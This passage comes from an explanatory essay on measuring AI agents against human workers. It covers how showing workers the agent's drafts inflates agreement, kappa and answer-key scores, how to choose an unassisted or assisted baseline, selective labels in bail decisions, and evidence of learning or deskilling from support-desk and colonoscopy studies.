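Agreement in the silent run also differs from the agent's accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, the agreement rate equals the agent's accuracy plus the share of cases in which both the agent and the worker are wrong, minus the share in which only the agent is right. In the silent run, both are wrong on 40 claims and only the agent is right on 80, so agreement is 4 points below the agent's accuracy. In the visible run, those counts are 80 and 32, so agreement is 4.8 points above it. The silent figure is only slightly closer to the agent's accuracy in this example, but it doesn't depend on how persuasive the drafts are.

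Some workers also move away from the agent. A worker who was about to approve a claim might see the agent recommend approval for a reason she knows to be false, look again, and deny it. If workers abandon a shared answer in a share *m* of the cases where they would have agreed, the formula becomes:

visible agreement = *A* + *s*(1 − *A*) − *mA*

In the spinal X-ray study analysed by Campagner and colleagues, where *s* was about 45%, *m* was about 9%.

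Even a small *m* matters when agreement is already high. In the insurance example there are about three matches for every disagreement, so the rise would disappear if workers abandoned 11.6% of the answers they shared with the agent. Workers seem unlikely to abandon that many in most runs. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that whether people changed their first answer depended mainly on whether it had matched the AI's. But a sceptical team may have a higher *m*, since Beck and colleagues found that people with a low opinion of AI also rejected more correct suggestions.

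If nobody moves away from the agent's answer after seeing it, an organisation that knows the switch rate, *s*, can calculate silent agreement from visible agreement. But it can't work out *s* from a visible run. Visible agreement of 84.8% could come from silent agreement of 81% and a switch rate of 20%, or from silent agreement of about 70% and a switch rate of 50%. Published switch rates vary too much to show which is right. They ran from about 10% to 45% in the four clinical studies. In *Why not both?* (2023), where people chose between two possible predictions, they ran from 34% to 50%, depending on what information came with the model's prediction.

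The formula also implies that showing the drafts raises measured agreement more for a poor agent than for a good one. At a switch rate of 40%, an agent with 60% silent agreement rises to 76%, while one with 80% rises to 88%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. Workers may switch less often for the poor agent, but only if they notice how poor it is. The gap would then shrink less.

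### Correcting for chance does not help

Evaluators often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the worker and the agent each approve half the claims, their answers would match 50% of the time by chance. The silent run's 76% agreement then gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.52. If both still approve half the claims in the visible run, kappa rises to about 0.70.

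Showing workers the drafts inflates kappa too. Kappa corrects for the matches that two unrelated sources would produce by luck, but not for those that occur because a worker read the agent's answer and adopted it. If chance agreement stays the same, showing the drafts raises kappa by 37% of the distance between its value in a hidden run and 1, the same proportion as for the agreement rate.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose worker and agent each approve 90% of claims and agree on 90%. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is 0.44. If each approved 50% of claims and they still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CroissantMiner* when they asked people to rate AI-extracted facts about datasets. Most of the ratings were "correct", so they supplemented a chance-corrected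 measure similar to kappa with one that is less affected by lopsided ratings. An organisation that compares kappas from two kinds of claim could mistake a difference in approval rates for a difference in the agent.

### When the answer is an amount

When the answer is an amount, workers can move part of the way toward the agent's suggestion. If a worker's weight of advice is *w*, the gap between her answer and the agent's shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size. Many evaluators square the gaps so that large ones count for more, and the squared gap shrinks to (1 − *w*)² times its original size.

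In the earlier refund example, the worker moved from $100 to $115 after the agent suggested $150. The gap between their answers fell from $50 to $35, or to 70% of its original size, and the squared gap fell from 2,500 to 1,225, or to 49%. A fairly modest weight of 0.3 on the agent's suggestion therefore roughly halves the squared gap. At 0.44, the weight that pathologists gave to an AI's estimates in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the squared gap would fall to 31% of its original size.

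These figures assume that everyone moves by the same fraction. If all the gaps start out the same size, and half the workers ignore the agent while the other half adopt its amount exactly, the average weight is 0.5. The average gap then halves, as expected from the rule, but the average squared gap also halves instead of falling to a quarter. People often either keep their own figure or move most of the way to the advice, so using the average weight in the formula can exaggerate the fall in squared gaps.

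An organisation may also count two amounts as a match if they are close enough. With a tolerance of $20 and a weight of 0.3, any original gap between $20 and about $28.50 becomes a match, so the agreement rate can rise even if no worker adopts the agent's exact figure.

### Labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the rise in agreement by comparing people who labelled text alone with people who could see a language model's suggestions. In total, 410 online workers made more than 7,000 annotations.

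The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19. For each excerpt, annotators chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on a health decision) or "Mistrust or Skepticism" (about vaccines). Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label usually counted if at least three of them chose it.

Each person worked in only one of four groups. The control group saw no suggestions. The second group saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", and the third saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI". For the fourth group, the program had already highlighted GPT-4's labels among the options.

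Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave. The ranges in the last column cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| People out of five who had to choose a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, annotators working alone left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. Showing the suggestions closed 68% to 78% of that gap, far more than expected from the clinicians' switch rates.

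Majority voting probably explains part of the difference. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a certain label. At least three will choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70%, at least three will choose it about 84% of the time, so a 25-point rise for each annotator becomes a 43-point rise for the majority. Real labels vary more than this, but the calculation suggests that the rise would be smaller with one worker per case, as in most shadow runs.

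Schroeder and colleagues then tested how good GPT-4 would appear with each set of human labels as the reference, meaning the answers counted as correct. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's labels that the model gave. If a model gives 12 labels, the reference has eight, and six are in both, precision is 6/12 and recall is 6/8. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.60 out of a maximum of 1.

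The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. For Llama 3.1, which the researchers tested in the same way, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the comparison labels came from people who had seen its own suggestions.

Agreement tended to rise most where people and the model had disagreed most. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while for discussion of life after the pandemic it stayed at 0.81. The switching formula roughly predicts this pattern, since agreement has more room to rise when silent agreement is low.

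The suggestions also changed what the excerpts appeared to show about the speakers. People working alone found four excerpts in which a speaker's vaccine decision was based on data, but with GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, they found 19. A company that sorts customer complaints by cause could get a similarly distorted picture of its problems from a visible run.

Haste doesn't seem to explain these results. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed comprehension questions about as often as the control group did.

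The size of the rise may not carry over to a claims department. The annotators were online workers with no particular knowledge of the communities they were reading about, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially easy to influence. The labels were also subjective, and in a preliminary exercise, people working alone reached only low to medium agreement with each other. An experienced assessor with a policy to consult has better grounds for rejecting a suggestion.

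The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4's suggestions were wrong. With 20 labels to consider, people may have overlooked some that applied. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, had an expert review texts on which humans and models had disagreed. The humans' original labels were usually correct, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5, which means that people had missed about half the cases for some labels. Some of the extra matches with GPT-4 may have come from people correcting similar omissions, but nobody can tell how many without auditing the answers.

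### Two parsers and three answer keys

An older experiment, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), found the same kind of inflation among trained people following detailed rules. It studied parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser identifies the word it depends on and the relation between them, such as subject or object.

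Five students at MIT, who had trained for two months and then spent months annotating text, worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth that of another parser, RBG. The researchers assigned these jobs at random and didn't tell the correctors where each analysis came from. Correctors had to mark every word as approved or changed, so they couldn't approve a word by overlooking it.

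This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the share of words where each parser matched the key on both the link and the relation.

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a student, then corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score the same on the key that students wrote themselves, but each scores higher than the other on the key made from its own output. Berzak and colleagues report these gains as error reductions of 39% for Turbo and 32% for RBG. Each figure is the rise in agreement divided by the largest possible rise, which equals *s* in the switching formula if nobody moves away. These values are close to the 37% in the insurance example, even though the people here were trained and had to mark every word.

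Each parser's measured agreement also rose by two or three points when it was scored against students' corrections of the other parser's output. The two parsers matched each other on 87% of words, more often than either matched the students' own key. When a student accepted an answer from Turbo that she would not have given herself, RBG had often given the same answer. Showing workers one agent's drafts can therefore also raise the measured agreement of another agent that produces similar drafts.

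Berzak and colleagues also checked whether the parsers had improved the keys. For each sentence, the fifth student compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing how they were made. These judges preferred the students' own key in 57% to 64% of the disagreements. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time when a corrector had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had given the approved answer. Most of the harm therefore came from answers peculiar to one parser.

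### Choosing between two agents

The parsers' scores matter to any organisation that wants to replace one agent with another, because reference answers influenced by the old agent can favour it over the new one. Suppose the insurer ran agent A in a visible run and now tests agent B on the same claims, using the workers' final answers as the reference. Both agents would have agreed with unassisted workers on 76% of claims, but the workers saw A's answers and switched to them on 88 claims. If B gives A's answer on 60 of those claims and the workers' original answer on the other 28, it gains 60 matches and loses 28. A's agreement rate is then 84.8% and B's is 79.2%.

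B could even be the more accurate of the two. The comparison would still favour A, because A has already influenced the answers.

Arda and colleagues show how large this advantage can be with recent models. Their benchmark tests how well AI systems extract 30 standard facts about a dataset, such as its licence, from the paper that describes it. People made the answer key by checking and correcting drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten of the papers, the team made a second key from drafts by another model, GPT-5.4. At least three people checked each entry in both keys, and a majority vote decided the answer.

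| Model scored | Key made from Sonnet 4.5's drafts | Key made from GPT-5.4's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

Each model easily outscores the other on the answer key made from its own drafts, so a buyer's choice of key would determine which model looks better. Neither the majority vote nor the checkers' knowledge that an AI had written the drafts removed this advantage.

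The other systems' scores changed by only 0.026 on average between the two keys, and their ranking stayed much the same, although some models from the same developer as the draft-writer also gained. This suggests that workers' answers from a visible run can still be useful for comparing two new agents if the workers saw neither agent's drafts. But the study covered only ten papers and had no key that people wrote without drafts.

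An organisation usually compares a new agent with the one it already uses. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of an older translation system. Across 24,220 English passages translated into Hindi, the corrected text was closer to the old system's output in 55.3% of passages, closer to a newer model's output in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest.

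Some of that difference could exist without any influence, since a translator working from scratch might happen to write more like the old system. The consequences for evaluation are clearer. Dhaipule and colleagues trained several versions of the new model and scored each on how closely its translations resembled the old corrections and on the share of passages that passed seven quality checks.

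The version trained to imitate the corrections had the highest score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, but it raised the pass rate by only 1.8 points. The version with the largest gain in pass rate, 14.9 points, had the lowest BLEU score, so an organisation that chose the version closest to past human work would have rejected it. Another AI model applied the seven checks behind the pass rate, but professional translators who applied them to a subset of passages found a similar gain of 13.8 points. One reason the BLEU and pass-rate rankings differed was that the company asked for everyday words in its style guide, while the old corrections had kept more formal ones.

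*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference often distorted the comparison of two medical tests only slightly, but distorted it seriously when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Showing workers only one agent's drafts creates the same imbalance, so it can seriously distort a comparison between agents.

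Removing the accepted drafts afterwards is a poor remedy. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), a study of how the choice of reference changes benchmark scores, does something similar as a check, leaving out items whose reference is identical to one of the answers being tested. In a visible run, this would remove every draft that a worker sent unchanged, including those that matched what she would have written anyway. On yes-or-no claims, only the cases where she rejected the agent's answer would remain, so the agent would score zero. A fair comparison needs audited answers, or answers from workers who have seen neither agent's drafts.

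### Telling inflation from improvement

Agreement may also rise because workers correct their own mistakes. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (2021), people who worked alone got 72% of labels right, compared with 78% and 79% for two groups with AI suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that groups with suggestions agreed more with each other and were more accurate. In *Why not both?*, switching to the model's answer improved people's accuracy in every condition.

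In the parser experiment, by contrast, the blind judges preferred the answers that students had produced without a parser. Suggestions can therefore make human answers better or worse, and agreement rises either way. In the insurance example, workers adopted 48 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so they made only eight more correct decisions than before. Agreement would also have reached 84.8% if 80 of those 88 answers had been right, or if none had.

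The insurer can separate these possibilities by auditing matches from a silent run and a visible run on comparable claims. In the silent run, worker and agent are both right on 720 claims and both wrong on 40. In the visible run, they are both right on 768 and both wrong on 80. So 48 of the 88 extra matches are corrections and 40 are new shared mistakes. Workers don't need to record an answer before they see the draft. If some workers also move away from the agent's answer, these figures are the net change in each kind of match.

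The agent and the worker are both wrong in 5.3% of matches in the silent run and 9.4% in the visible one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the insurer would need to audit roughly 600 matches from each run.

Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among workers who all saw the same suggestions can overstate the quality of their work, so it can't replace this audit. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 example in which annotators labelling parts of speech agreed with each other 92.8% of the time when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), people reviewed disputed labels with the models' candidates highlighted. The paper suggests repeating the review without highlights to estimate how much they influenced the result.

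The auditor may also need information that neither the worker nor the agent had. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects a disease at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the AI was scored against a human reading of the same image, or against a reference the reviewers could not identify. One commercial product detected 92.3% of cases when scored against a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% when scored against 3D scans read by blinded readers. These figures come from separate evaluations, so the reference may not account for the whole difference. But many of these lesions don't show up on ordinary dental X-rays, so a person and a program looking at the same X-ray can agree that a diseased tooth is healthy.

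A claims auditor who reads only the claim file can have the same problem. Hiding the agent's answer keeps the audit independent of the agent, but the auditor still has to inspect the car to find out that a garage charged for a part it never fitted.

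## Whether to judge the agent against unassisted or assisted workers

An organisation that has audited every answer still has to decide whether to compare the agent's accuracy with that of unassisted or assisted workers. In the insurance example, the agent is right on 80% of claims in both kinds of run. The workers are right on 88% when they work alone, but their accuracy changes when they can see the agent's answers.

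### Three performances and the decisions they serve

The organisation can measure the worker alone, the agent alone, and the worker with the agent. Each practical decision compares two of them.

| Decision | Performance now | Performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent take over some cases from unassisted workers | Worker alone | Agent alone |
| Give workers the agent's drafts | Worker alone | Worker with agent |
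| Stop having workers review the drafts and let the agent act by itself | Worker with agent | Agent alone |

With an audit, a silent run supplies both figures for the first decision, and a visible run supplies both for the third. The second decision needs one figure from each run. A visible run alone can't show whether the drafts help, because it doesn't measure how workers perform without them.

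Both figures should also come from the cases the decision is about. If the agent will take over only windscreen claims, the workers' accuracy on house fires is irrelevant.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards for people working with AI. "Human augmentation" means that people do better with the AI than without it. "Human-AI synergy" means that the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone. The three researchers accept augmentation as a useful test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In other cases they look for synergy, because without it an organisation could do at least as well by using the people or the AI alone.

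### How the baseline moves

When the workers saw the agent's answers, they adopted 48 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so they got 888 of the 1,000 claims right instead of 880.

The agent's shortfall has therefore grown from 8 points to 8.8, even though its agreement rate has risen from 76% to 84.8%. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would wrongly think the agent was catching up with the workers.

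Now suppose the workers are less careful and adopt 80 wrong answers along with the 48 right ones.

| | Workers alone | Adopt 48 right, 40 wrong | Adopt 48 right, 80 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the workers get right | 880 | 888 | 848 |
| Claims the agent gets right | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Agent's shortfall, in percentage points | 8.0 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Agreement rate | 76% | 84.8% | 88.8% |

In the last column the agent looks better on both measures, but only because it has made the workers' answers worse. If the workers adopted every answer the agent gave, agreement would reach 100% and the shortfall would disappear, but 80 more customers would get the wrong decision than before the trial.

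Whether the drafts help depends on how well workers tell good suggestions from bad ones. The agent is right and the unassisted worker wrong on 80 claims, and the reverse holds on 160. If workers who see the drafts adopt the agent's answer on a share *p* of the 80 claims and a share *q* of the 160, they gain 80*p* right answers and lose 160*q*. The drafts therefore help only if *q* is less than half of *p*.

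The insurer therefore benefits only if its workers switch to wrong answers less than half as often as they switch to right ones. The workers in the middle column adopt 60% of the right answers, so the insurer benefits only if they adopt less than 30% of the wrong ones. They adopt 25%, while the careless workers adopt 50%.

The factor of one half is specific to this agent. In general:

break-even *q* = *p* × (cases only the agent gets right) / (cases only the worker gets right)

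If the agent and the workers were equally accurate, the fraction would be 1, and workers would gain as long as they adopted the agent's right answers more readily than its wrong ones. If the agent were more accurate, workers could gain even by adopting its answers at random.

Comparing percentages with different bases is an easy way to get this calculation wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's advice. To calculate each physician's net benefit, the paper subtracts from this figure the percentage of initially right diagnoses that the physician overturned, which has a different base.

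The careless claims workers would do well on that measure. They corrected 48 of their 120 wrong answers (40%) and changed 80 of their 880 right answers to wrong ones (9%), for a net benefit of 31 points. Yet they ended up with 32 fewer correct decisions. The physicians may well have improved, but showing that requires counting correct diagnoses.

### Do people with an AI beat the better of the two?

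Suppose the insurer buys a better agent and gives it to less experienced workers, reversing the accuracies. The agent is now right on 880 claims, and the workers alone are right on 800. On 160 claims only the agent is right, and on 80 only the worker is. If the workers still adopt 60% of the agent's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, they will be right on 876 claims (720 + 96 + 60). That is 76 more than they got right alone, but 4 fewer than the agent.

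Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, as in a visible run.

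The average conceals a sharp split. Combinations beat the better party by 0.46 when the people were stronger alone, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a team that used the same experimental design for several tasks, two of which show the split:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
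| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They may be right, but the insurance example shows the same pattern without that difference in judgment. With identical switch rates in both cases, assisted workers did better than unassisted workers when the workers were stronger than the agent (888 against 880), but worse than the agent alone when the agent was stronger (876 against 880).

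The type of task may matter too. Combinations fell short of the better party by 0.27 on decisions but beat it by 0.19 on tasks such as writing. The 0.19 figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to expect more from drafted replies than from drafted claims decisions.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with an AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with an AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

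AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the analysis reached the same conclusion as the earlier, manual review from an almost entirely different set of studies. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused this.

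Trials with doctors fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of medical second opinions, summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the two later trials, AI improved doctors' results, but doctors with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

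*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports one exception. People who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the better of the two alternatives (0.484). But people in the "human-only" alternative weren't completely unassisted, because they had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm.

The strongest challenge to the pessimistic reading is that these experiments usually gave participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, human–AI combinations beat the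 better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12; without it, they fell short by 0.17.

Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback at random, so this idea is promising but not established. It matters for a visible run because workers use the agent for weeks and may get better at judging its drafts. If they learn how their cases turned out, their accuracy in the first week could understate their later accuracy. A claims assessor who hears about a mistake only if the customer appeals, for example, won't learn much.

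### One experiment with all three performances

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues measured all three performances on one task, judging whether statements were true or false. Participants judged some statements alone and others with a prediction from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also tested having the AI handle the cases it was confident about and people handle the rest while seeing its prediction. They then used the participants' responses to predict the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access.

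| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | – |
| People with the AI's prediction | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI on confident cases, people with AI on the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o was 4.4 points more accurate than unassisted people, but only 1 point more accurate than assisted people. The choice of baseline matters even more with Sol, whose lead would be about 17 points over unassisted people and 3 over assisted people.

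People still improved on GPT-4o's accuracy when they handled only its uncertain cases. Showing them its prediction on those cases raised overall accuracy by just 0.2 points, which could be chance. With Sol, the best arrangement would still send people about 14% of the statements, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Sol is probably more accurate than its score, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked.

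The predictions for Sol assume that people would respond to a 90% confident prediction from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. That assumption is plausible when people see only a number, but less plausible when they see a fluent draft with reasons.

### The case for each baseline

People who favour the assisted baseline point out that once a company has given its workers the drafts, nobody will work without them, so the real alternative to automatic handling is a worker with the agent. For example, if the insurer with the better agent and the less experienced workers compared the agent with unassisted workers, it would expect automation to raise accuracy by 8 points, from 80% to 88%. But its workers already reach 87.6% with the drafts, so the actual gain would be 0.4 points. Automation might still be worthwhile because it saves the workers' time.

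The opposing view is that a baseline is useless for measuring the agent if the agent can change it. The agent's shortfall against the careless workers was only 4.8 points because its own mistakes had lowered their accuracy. If a new version of the agent were right on 30 more claims, and its better drafts raised the workers' accuracy by the same amount, the shortfall would stay the same and wouldn't show the improvement.

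Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. If a company already uses the drafts and is considering automation, the assisted worker is the right comparison, as long as the drafts help. If they don't, this comparison leaves out the company's best option, which is to have workers answer without drafts. For example, an insurer choosing between careless assisted workers at 84.8% and automation at 80% would keep the workers and their drafts, even though switching the drafts off would bring the workers back to 88%. The insurer can know this only if it has measured its workers without the agent.

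### When the right answer depends on what happens next

An auditor can usually work out whether the insurer should have paid a claim, whichever way the worker decided. Other decisions can be judged only by later events, which the decision itself may prevent. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare the agent, the unassisted worker and the assisted worker in such cases. The paper applies it to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person without payment or to require cash bail.

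If a judge requires bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to verification bias, which can also distort a partial audit.

In the trial, judges saw a computer-generated risk score and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing someone who goes on to offend, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. They can't observe the second kind directly, but they can estimate how its frequency differs between the two halves. Because the split was random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. If judges release fewer of these people in one half, more of them in that half should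 be facing unnecessary bail.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each half:

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 180 | 174 | −6 |
| Released, did not offend | 570 | 566 | −4 |
| Unnecessary bail | Unknown | Unknown | +4 |

Showing the score prevents six wrong releases and adds four unnecessary bails, so it reduces total errors by two. We can calculate this without knowing how many unnecessary bails there were originally. A court that considers one kind of error worse can give it more weight.

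In the real data, which covered 1,891 first arrests, the judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of wrong decisions, so a court that relied on the agreement rate would have recorded an improvement that the study didn't find.

Comparing the judges with the score alone is harder because the score never decided a case. When the score recommended release and the judge required bail, the outcome of following the score is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range for the difference, but it still showed that the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judges' own decisions. In the final version of the paper, they report that the judges alone were clearly better if an unnecessary bail counts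 as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. With less weight on unnecessary bail, the researchers could not tell which was better.

These are interim results for a simple formula based on age and criminal history, so they provide little evidence about how an agent that reads a whole file would perform. The method is easier to apply to such an agent than the result, but it depends on several assumptions. Cases must be chosen at random to come with a recommendation, and every kind of case must have some chance of coming with one and some chance of coming without. The person affected must not know whether the decision-maker saw the recommendation, because knowing could change how that person behaves. A support worker would break this condition by telling a customer "our AI suggests a refund".

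The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. The assumption is hard to meet at a support desk, where the same worker may handle 30 tickets a day, half of them with drafts, and carry habits picked up from the drafts over to the rest.

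## Whether an unassisted baseline can still be measured

After an organisation switches off an agent's drafts, its workers may not go back to working as they did before. They may have learned from the drafts, or got out of practice while relying on them. They may be using a chatbot in another window. And if they know that the organisation is comparing them with software, they may try harder than usual.

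### Support staff during an outage

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received an AI assistant earlier than others. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and workers could ignore them. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average.

The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020 an engineer crashed it with a load test, and the share of chats without any suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Outages like this let the researchers see how people who had got used to the assistant worked without it.

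During outages, workers were still faster than before they had the assistant. Their chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. The gain during outages grew with exposure, from hardly any a month after workers got the assistant to a clear one after three months. Only workers who had followed many of its suggestions in their first month got faster during outages, and those who had mostly ignored it did not, even after long access.

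That pattern looks like learning, although people who follow suggestions may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and different kinds of chat may have come in during them. The gain, for instance, looks larger with the assistant off than on, which is odd. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem. A worker might finish sooner because she has learned what to ask first, or because she now repeats a stock reply. So this is fairly good evidence that the assistant changed how people worked when it was off, but weaker evidence that it made them better. Clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, also triggered fewer of an AI's red alerts as a trial went on.

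### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors in Poland seem to have changed in the opposite direction. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. From then on, the software was active only on some days, chosen at random.

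The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

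| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 points, with a margin of error running from 1.6 to 10.5.

The last two rows show how this could distort a trial's results. Detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. Yet someone who compared only days with and without the AI would conclude that it raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such software because doctors in the "no AI" group were also using AI on other patients.

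The study's before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload may be responsible. The doctors may not have been twice as busy, though, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists. As a result, the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

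Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started highest, as would be expected if their high autumn rates were due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A larger follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

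| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

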